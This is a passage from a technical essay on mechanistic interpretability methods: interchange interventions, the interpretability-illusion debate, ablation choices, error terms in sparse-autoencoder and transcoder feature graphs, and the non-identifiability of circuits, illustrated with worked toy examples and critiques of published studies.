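- checking whether the earlier heads write to the direction.

Even the successful swap in the residual stream creates a combination that no prompt produces. The order of the names is a common cause of the position signal and of where each name appears in the prompt. After the swap, the signal indicates that "John" came first while the base prompt has "John" second, or the reverse. The resulting wrong answer shows how the later heads use the signal, so an unnatural combination is not always a flaw in an experiment. If the researchers had replaced the activations at every position, the signal and the names would have agreed and the model would have answered "Mary", as it does on the source prompt.

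### The reply from the method's developers

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". Their paper, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), responds to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), a longer version of the same work. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the paper it criticises.

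The first objection concerns a toy network in the longer version. The network copies its input x to hidden units 1 and 3, keeps unit 2 at 0, and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Only unit 3 carries the signal to the output, because unit 1 is disconnected from the output and unit 2 is dormant. Swapping activations along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 transfers x as completely as swapping unit 3.

Wu and colleagues apply the first test above to unit 3, the direction everyone considers correct. After they remove its disconnected part, only 20% of its effect remains. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

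The 20% figure holds only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length one. If the researcher rescales it to length one, as a projection onto a direction requires, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so unit 3 keeps its whole effect. The illusory diagonal then keeps its whole effect too, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than unit 3 does. So the objection is right that the test cannot pick out the correct direction in this network, although the 20% figure overstates the case against the test. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

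The toy network illustrates a broader point that Wu and colleagues make in their reply. Natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, and a network need not keep this variation separate from the variation it uses. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues think a swap that works partly through the disconnected part reveals how the network represents information.

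They also consider the evidence weak. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right, so they see a swap that flips only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They add that the log odds can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is correct but not typical of the experiment, where the average log odds were about 3.3, so a 46.7% decrease takes the odds from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the longer version of their paper that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would reliably flip the prediction.

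The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to implement the rule "return the source answer", which tells us little about how the model stores facts. The conference version does say that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits to a small dataset.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the task with Mary and John. Intervening on the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions, and intervening on the MLP flipped 4%. Both groups therefore agree on where the position signal is, but disagree about whether a partial effect at a site the network hardly uses is misleading or merely weak.

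Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site as a reference value, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part can therefore exceed that of the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example above with u held fixed, one diagonal changes Y by +0.5 per unit difference in a and the other by −0.5, so together they have no effect.

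The researchers compared the effects of swapping a learned direction and swapping the whole state at 18,221 sites in the residual streams of six language models with up to a billion parameters. Learned directions had significantly larger effects at 16,489 of these sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but the whole state did not, even when they swapped the whole state together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of replacing the entire input. When they retrained the directions to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared.

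These results support both Makelov and colleagues' claim that such effects are common and the suspicion in the reply that the training procedure produces them. But they weaken the advice to search in the residual stream, since all the sites were there. The comparison also can't show whether a direction is illusory. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%), while the illusory direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden state.

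A hidden common cause also limits the comparison. If a site contains both X and K, swapping the whole site replaces all of K along with X. Let β = 1 and γ = −1, and take two inputs that differ only in u, by 1. Y rises by 1 through X and falls by 1 through K, so the swap has no net effect even though X affects Y. Makelov and colleagues consider this kind of cancellation possible but find it implausible in every MLP that shows the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that only the net effect reaches the output. Their argument is good for deciding whether the site matters, but it doesn't help identify what X does.

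### How far interventions stray from natural activations

Unnatural combinations are also common outside learned MLP directions. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that simple geometry makes them hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc, with the source at its right edge and the base at its top. Taking the first unit from the source and the second from the base gives a point outside the disc, at √2 times its radius from the centre.

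They prove that swaps of individual units always stay within the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the units' values. A convex set must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Units that have a common cause rarely fill such a box. In the running example, the swapped states are rare but not impossible, because normally distributed inputs can take any value.

Grant and colleagues then compared natural activations with those produced by three interventions on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applying the version of distributed alignment search used on Alpaca. They measured the earth mover's distance between the two sets of activations, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three interventions,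 this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They caution that this doesn't make the interventions invalid.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix that maps the added part to zero, that layer's output doesn't change. If later layers use only the sign of a quantity, a swap can give it an unusual size without changing what the network does. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim, because a change that leaves the final output the same may still alter an intermediate layer that the claim describes.

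They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive in that context. In their example, a network has three ReLU units and answers class A if their total is positive. One kind of class-A input activates the first unit, another kind activates the second, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the classes' average activations to either of two kinds of class-B activation makes the network answer A. But for one kind, this activates only the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who saw only the answer would think that the intervention had worked through the normal mechanism.

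The same pathway can produce different behaviour in other contexts. In an extension of the example, a context variable feeds the final layer, which can also answer C. The intervention gives the expected A when the context variable is below 0.75, but it gives C between 0.75 and 1, where natural inputs never do. Experiments run only below 0.75 would miss this, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects the next layer.

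Adding a penalty when training an alignment can reduce divergence. For each swap, the penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the high-level model predicts after the swap. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

A modified version penalises only the directions that stand for high-level variables. In a test on synthetic activations from ten classes, using it in place of the usual objective reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy on held-out classes from 99.7% to 99.9%. The alignments also transferred better between a set of closely spaced classes and a set of widely spaced ones. It is not yet known whether the modified version works on a language model. The paper acknowledges that smaller divergence makes hidden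 pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and that it has no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

To test whether a component matters, researchers often ablate it by replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average activation, or its activation on a randomly chosen prompt. The last option, resampled ablation, is an interchange intervention with a random source.

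Zero and the average are the same in the running example, because X has a mean of 0. Adding a constant of 5 separates them, so that X = u + a + 5. X − K then averages 5 and still has a variance of 1. The table shows the results of ablating X without a leak, with β = 0.5.

| Ablation | New value of X | Mean squared change in Y | Share of runs with X − K more than 3 from its usual average |
|---|---|---|---|
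| None | unchanged | 0 | 0.27% |
| Zero | 0 | 6.75 | 97.7% |
| Mean | 5 | 0.5 | 0.27% |
| Resampled | its value on a random input | 1 | 8.3% |

**Zero ablation** does worst here. It produces an unusual combination in nearly every run. It greatly overstates how much information X carries about the input, because 93% of the mean squared change in Y comes from removing the constant 5, which is the same for every input. Zeroing a component can also shrink the residual stream and so trigger the rescaling part of self-repair. Zero ablation is safer for a feature that is inactive on most prompts, because zero is then its usual value.

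**Mean ablation** may set a component to a value it never takes, even though the method looks best in the table. If a position signal is +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, its average is 0, which represents neither position. Similarly, in Grant and colleagues' example with three ReLU units, class A has two kinds of activation. At their average, all three units are inactive, so the network no longer answers A.

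That also weakens an argument in their paper. Projecting the altered activations onto the line between the two natural ones removed the answer A, and they took this as confirmation that divergence had caused that answer. But the projected point is exactly this average, so the network would have rejected it anyway.

**Resampled ablation** always sets X to a value it has on some input, but that value may be inconsistent with K. Resampling X and K together from one input keeps them consistent, but this is a full leak. Resampling them from two separate inputs makes them independent and breaks their relation to everything else that depends on u.

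None of the three ablations prevents a leak into K. If the ablation also replaces a fraction λ of K by the same rule, the estimated slope is β + λγ/2 whichever one is used. The choice of ablation changes only how unusual the resulting activations are. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found in their benchmark that no choice is best in every network.

### Whether any intervention escapes both faults

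Correcting the activations after a clean swap to restore the natural correlation between X and K also restores the confounding. In the running example, inputs with X = X′ have an average K of X′/2. If the researcher sets K to this value, the estimated slope is β + γ/2, the same confounded slope estimated from recordings.

Grant and colleagues' penalty carries the same risk if the high-level model omits K. The penalty compares the swapped activation with an average of natural activations that have the right X. K equals X′/2 in that average, so training would favour a subspace that moves K along with X. Adding K to the high-level model avoids this, but the researcher then needs natural examples with the right values of both variables.

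Choosing source inputs that have the same u as the base avoids both faults. Then K′ = K, so a leak of any size leaves K unchanged. After the swap, X − K equals a′, which has its usual variance of 1. Y changes by β(X′ − X), so the estimated slope is β.

Imperfect matching still reduces both problems. If u has a correlation of 0.8 between source and base inputs, the error from a full leak falls from γ/2 to γ/6, and the variance of X − K after a clean swap falls from 3 to 1.4. In a language model, researchers could match prompts on their topic, length and most of their words, in the hope that these account for most of what the components share. They still have to guess which common causes matter, because matching on the wrong ones leaves both problems in place.

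Matching has another drawback when the researcher learns the direction by gradient descent, because it makes K dormant, which is one of the two conditions for the illusion. But on matched pairs, the whole-state swap is a fair reference for the effect of X. If X and K are the only variables at the site, the swap leaves K unchanged and changes Y by exactly β(X′ − X). In the earlier example with β = 0, the diagonal appears to have an effect of 0.5, while the whole-state swap correctly gives zero.

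The researcher can also change the input instead of the activations. Changing only a moves X and leaves K unchanged, and every resulting activation is natural because an actual input produced it. The change in Y gives β only because a affects Y solely through X. A word in a prompt usually affects later components by many routes, so suitable inputs may be hard to find.

Both methods need some inputs that change X without changing K. If *a* has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, matched swaps still give the right slope, but they move X only slightly. An unmatched clean swap then makes the typical gap between X and K about 14 times its natural size. If *a* never varies, X always equals K, and only an unnatural combination of X and K can separate their effects.

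## Feature graphs with an unexplained remainder

A researcher who swaps activations has to know which part of the network to swap. In the running example, X and K are separate units, but a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it makes a poor variable. Many researchers instead learn a dictionary of features and use those features as the nodes of the graph. No dictionary reproduces the activations exactly, and the part it misses still affects later layers.

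### Features plus an error

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one site in a network, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder computes an activation fᵢ for each feature, which is zero for most features on any one input. Its decoder multiplies each fᵢ by a fixed direction vᵢ and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the original activation x as

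x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

where b is a constant and ε is the error, defined as whatever the rest of the sum leaves over. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder accepts some error in exchange for fewer active features.

Because the equation is exact, a researcher can substitute the right-hand side for x without changing the network's output. The features and the error then become variables in the causal model, and the researcher can overwrite one while holding the others fixed.

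The error can contain part of a concept that has a feature, as well as concepts that have none. One common form of the penalty shrinks feature activations, so a feature may record only part of X. If it records 80%, the other 20% is in the error, and swapping the feature changes Y by 0.8β(X′ − X), which understates the effect of X by a fifth.

### How the error confounds

The first layer of the running example can be treated as one activation with coordinates X, K and B. If the dictionary captures only X, the error consists of K and B. When β = 0 and γ = 1, u affects the feature X directly and Y through the error. A graph of only X and Y therefore has a hidden common cause, u, even though each activation equals its features plus its error.

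The error can also be a common cause. If a second feature in layer 2 also reads K, the error influences both layer-2 features. Both situations are likely in a real network, because the error depends on the same input as the features, and later layers read the sum of the features and the error.

In recordings, adding the error to a regression of Y on X removes the confounding, as adding K did earlier. Yin and colleagues leave the error out of their sparse regressions.

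A small error can confound as much as a large one. Suppose the network stores K at a tenth of its size, Y multiplies it by ten, and the dictionary captures X and B but misses K. The error then accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 3.01, so the dictionary explains 99.7%. X and Y still have a correlation of 0.5, which comes entirely from u, and u affects Y through the error.

### Sparse feature circuits

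Marks and colleagues keep the errors in their graphs. They used dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then built each graph in four steps:

1. Rewrite each activation as features plus an error, and treat every feature and every error at each token position as a node.
2. Estimate from gradients how much the model's output would change if each node took its value from a source prompt.
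3. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge between the remaining nodes in the same way, holding the nodes in between fixed, and keep the strong ones.

An error node can have arrows into it as well as out of it, so the graph can show which earlier features influence the error.

The main task was subject–verb agreement, where the model must prefer "has" after a singular subject and "have" after a plural one. To test a graph, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value. They scored the result on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node at its average. Recovering most of the performance took about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma. Recovering half of it with individual neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The researchers did not test the first third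 of each graph, because early nodes mostly respond to specific words, which differed between the training and test prompts.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is not entirely fair, because an error node contains as many numbers as the whole activation. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors "severely disrupts the model" and limits how well a circuit of any size can perform. Removing only the attention and MLP errors does less damage, which makes sense because nearly everything one layer passes to later ones goes through the residual stream.

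They also ran Pythia on the reconstruction at a single site, without the error, and measured the effect. The table gives the results for the residual stream. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. The last column compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the whole stream to zero.

| Layer | Variance explained | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
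|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.24 | 97% |
| 1 | 85% | 0.45 | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.55 | 94% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.55 | 92% |

Layer 3 has one of the smallest errors by variance but the largest increase in loss. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.58 means that the probability of the right token typically falls by 44%. "95% recovered" makes this sound minor because it compares the increase with the effect of zeroing the stream, which raises the loss by roughly 12.

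The error left unexplained by a feature graph can have little effect on a particular task even if it matters a great deal in general. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They removed 55 features of Pythia that they judged irrelevant to the task, most of which detected gendered words. On a balanced test set, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Agreement with gender stayed near chance even after they retrained the classifier on the original biased data. If the errors had carried a strong gender signal, retraining could easily have made the classifier rely on gender again.

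### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes activations but not how an MLP computes its output. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, and the strength of this effect varies from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders, which use a large set of sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. These were fairly hard prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also compound,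 because earlier reconstructions alter the input to each later layer.

To study one prompt, researchers add back the error at each MLP. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps. The result is a local replacement model, which matches every activation of the original on that prompt. With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each arrow represents one contribution.

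Error nodes in attribution graphs have no incoming arrows, unlike those in sparse feature circuits. Suppose an MLP computes K from u and the transcoder misses K, with β = 0 and γ = 1. The graph has an arrow from the error to Y but none from u to the error, so tracing Y's causes backwards stops at the error. Raising u by 1 raises Y by 1 in the network but leaves Y unchanged in the local replacement model, where the error keeps its old value. A sparse feature circuit could include the route from u through the error to Y, although it would not show what the error computes.

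Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms from the original. To check this, they perturbed features in the original model. The resulting changes were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

Freezing the attention patterns hides some causes without leaving any trace in the error nodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend. If a word affected one feature directly and another by changing an attention pattern, the graph would omit the second effect. All the error nodes could still be zero, because freezing the attention patterns doesn't change any activation on the original prompt.

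### How much the features carry

Ameisen and colleagues also introduced two measures of how much of the computation passes through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- **Completeness** is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and input tokens, not from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
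- **Replacement** is the share of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass only through features.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The two figures are compatible because errors enter at each step of a path. If errors supply 5% of the input at each step and a typical path has four steps, about a fifth of the influence on the output starts at an error.

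Both measures average over the whole graph, so a high score does not rule out a strong hidden common cause of two particular features. The 5% of input that comes from errors could be concentrated on those two. The scores also exclude effects that work through attention patterns.

Later papers treat the remainder in different ways. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores on graphs of whole conversations. The scores rose with the number of turns, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each MLP and keeps the errors as nodes without incoming arrows. It notes that these errors are specific to one prompt, so the rewritten model matches the original only on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes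 nodes for input tokens, features and outputs but not for errors, so any common cause that the transcoders miss is hidden again.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the approach of Marks and colleagues, adding an error term to each reconstruction of the residual stream. In each example, 10,700 to 31,100 features differed between the two prompts and so received a score. A readable graph must omit almost all of these, and each omission can hide a common cause even if the dictionary is complete.

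The size of the error is also weak evidence of whether the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* explain a similar share, 70–80%, although results for autoencoders on synthetic data may not apply to them.

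A dictionary can match the network's behaviour and still give the wrong graph. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and that the sparsity penalty encourages this. For example, the chain P → Q → R could become P → Q and P → R, which makes P a common cause of Q and R and deletes the true arrow from Q to R. The errors can be zero for both graphs, so the error nodes would not reveal the mistake, but changing Q in the original network would.

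### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the error hides common causes, a larger dictionary might capture them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If inserting a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature probably adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature probably overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already has, so the stitched dictionary counts the same information twice.

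In their forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report the results of adding each of 1,536 features to a dictionary of 768. To classify the features, they compared each one's direction with every direction in the smaller dictionary and called a feature novel if its highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was below 0.7.

| Highest similarity | Reduces the error | Increases the error | Total |
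|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The post gives the novel share as 35%, and Lin and Liu cite the later paper for "approximately one-third", but in this table the share is 43%. The exact share depends on a threshold that Bussmann and Leask chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and 281 of the supposedly familiar features also reduced the error. The table does clearly show that the smaller dictionary lacks features that the larger one has.

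One feature missing from the smaller dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in that dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the phrase activates this feature, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger dictionary. In a graph built on the smaller dictionary, much of what the model represents about "make sure" would therefore be in the error. If that part of the error influenced two features in the graph, it would be a hidden common cause of both.

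Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the dictionary size 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 features, reduced the mean squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, which is still 42% of its original value. The last doubling removed only about 6% of the remaining error.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to see whether it could express them as sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it also left a large remainder.

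Combined features affect the graph because they share causes. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each form. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each shape activates one feature instead of two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary.

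Suppose colour and form are independent, and the graph contains only the features. With six features, the three colours share a hidden common cause, as do the three forms, so 6 of the 15 pairs need a two-headed arrow. With nine features, every feature depends on both colour and form, so all 36 pairs need one. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error while increasing the number of feature pairs that share a hidden common cause.

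Even the random initialization of a dictionary can change the variables. EleutherAI's *SAE seed similarity* compared two independently trained dictionaries of 32,000 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M and found that only 53% matched. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between dictionaries of the same size, but they used a looser criterion. EleutherAI required a one-to-one match in both the encoder and the decoder.

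Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary's size to suit the task. For a causal graph, this means causal sufficiency depends on both the dictionary and which of its features the researcher keeps.

### Recording the remainder and explaining it

An error node represents what the features do not capture, and a researcher can intervene on it to measure its effect. Explaining the node would require replacing it with variables whose meaning is known. Marks and colleagues could not interpret their error nodes directly, so they labelled each one according to its position in the graph and the features around it.

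Swapping the whole error measures only its net effect, which can hide larger, opposing effects like those of K and B in the first interchange intervention. In GPT-2 small, an error node for the residual stream contains 768 numbers, so it could combine many such effects. Setting the error to its average also creates unnatural activations.

The earlier test for common causes is more targeted. The researcher changes one word of the prompt and holds the modelled features at their old values. If only the error can respond and the output changes, the error carries the influence of that word. The researcher has to run this test in the original network because the errors in an attribution graph are constants.

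Stitching can explain part of an error by adding features to the dictionary. Adding one for "make sure", for example, moves that influence out of the error and into its own node, which researchers can swap separately. But the smaller error that remains still has to be explained in the same way. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* argues that newer dictionaries have made features more interpretable but have not helped researchers understand the error, which might be irreducible. Rare concepts will probably be the last to get their own features, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that training on reconstruction favours frequent ones.

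## Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a feature dictionary had no error and every swap changed only its target, more than one explanation could pass all the tests. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Hidden common causes can make a quantity unidentifiable, as with the two networks in the first section that gave identical recordings of X and Y. But some explanations remain ambiguous even when nothing is hidden.

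### An exhaustive search of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They compared a "where-then-what" strategy, which finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts, with the "what-then-where" strategy of distributed alignment search.

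Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

To test the "where, then what" strategy, which finds a circuit before interpreting it, the researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it removed. 85 circuits made no errors. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value can be read from the unit's activation. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

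The "what, then where" search started from two of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could implement. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tried to match each formula's intermediate steps to every subset of units and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

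Those 159 matches passed a fairly strict test. In the second formula, no input makes both intermediate steps true, because "only the first" excludes "only the second". A swap can make both true, and even then the network gave the output the formula predicts.

When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

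The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Which of these explanations conflict

The counts partly reflect how the researchers define a conflict. They treat two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two working copies of an algorithm, and then both explanations are true. Each of the 85 circuits is a part of the network that can do the task alone. The researchers already know every arrow in the network, so the circuits are not competing claims about which arrows exist.

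Conflicting interpretations of a circuit's units can pass the same test if it uses only recorded activations, which makes it a weak test. Suppose two units, P and Q, each equal the sum of two binary inputs, and the network computes exclusive-or by outputting 1 when P + Q = 2 and 0 otherwise. One could interpret P as OR (at least 1) and Q as AND (equal to 2), or the other way round. Both interpretations fit every recording because P and Q have the same causes and are always equal.

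Swapping a value between inputs can distinguish the two interpretations. If the base input is (0, 1), then P = Q = 1. Taking P = 2 from the source input (1, 1) makes P + Q = 3, so the network outputs 0. If P were OR and Q were AND, the output would still be 1, so the first interpretation is wrong. Swapping Q instead rules out the second in the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group, distinguishes two sources of ambiguity, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that many models fit the same data, and the remedy is to restrict which models are admissible. The remedy for overdetermination is to test the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

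The earlier toy network, in which A and B copy the same binary input, shows how targeted interventions can narrow the possible explanations to one. If the researcher knows only that the output always equals the input, four functions of A and B are possible.

| What the output computes | Input 0, set A to 1 | Input 0, set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
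| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Two interventions on single components distinguish these functions, although no ordinary input does. If the interventions show that the function is "A or B", the researcher knows exactly how the output depends on A and B. But A alone and B alone are both smallest circuits that reproduce the behaviour, so a search for "the" circuit has no unique answer even when the researcher knows everything about the network.

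Single-component interventions are also enough for three copies, provided the researcher both activates one copy at a time when the input is 0 and silences one at a time when the input is 1. With four copies, these interventions miss the six settings in which two copies are 1 and two are 0. The results are then consistent with 2⁶ = 64 possible functions, and the researcher has to overwrite two copies at once to distinguish them.

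### Circuits that change with the data

Circuit searches in language models often return different circuits when researchers repeat them under slightly different conditions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. In other experiments, they paraphrased the prompts, varied the strength of the intervention, or changed how the method combines scores across prompts.

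To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 score 80/120, or about 0.67. They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

Part of the instability comes from the effects themselves. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, without the usual gradient approximation, it varied widely from prompt to prompt. The same happens in the running example, where swapping X for X′ changes Y by β(X′ − X). Although β is fixed, the measured effect has a standard deviation of 2|β| over independent pairs of inputs. Its average is zero, so a method that averages signed effects over such pairs would give X no importance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs in which the swap always moves the answer in the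 same direction, but then the score depends on their choice of pairs as well as on the network.

A threshold makes the problem worse, because a small change in an edge's average can add it to the circuit or remove it.

Méloux and colleagues treat this instability as a symptom of non-identifiability. They may be partly right, but either problem can occur without the other. Using more prompts reduces random variation in the scores, but it would never settle whether A or B is "the" circuit in the toy network. A search that always tests B first would return the same circuit every time, even if another circuit worked equally well. The researchers' advice to resample the data and report how much the circuit changes is sensible, but it addresses only the instability.

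### When any algorithm fits any network

The exhaustive searches matched each variable to whole units. Distributed alignment search also allows rotated directions, and the general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require even that much structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers can convert a layer's activations into new coordinates by any reversible function, swap one of the coordinates, and convert back. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

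- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for a randomly initialised transformer with exact arithmetic. They acknowledge that the third may fail in theory, but think it usually holds in practice.

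The proof puts the algorithm's variable V in one coordinate and enough information to identify the whole input in the others. Suppose a researcher replaces the V of one input (the base) with a different V from another input (the source). The result combines the source's V with coordinates that identify the base, and no ordinary input produces this combination. The reversible function can therefore send it to any unused activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

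For exclusive-or, V can be any binary variable that is 0 for some inputs and 1 for others. The four inputs and two values of V make eight combinations. Four come from ordinary inputs and already give the right output. The other four arise only from swaps, so whoever designs the function can choose their results. The function then works as a lookup table, and passing the test reveals nothing about how the network computes its answer.

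Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting" and note that the theorem does not guarantee training would find such a function. They therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as alignment maps.

Their main language experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These random models do not solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the maps themselves must have learned to produce the right answers.

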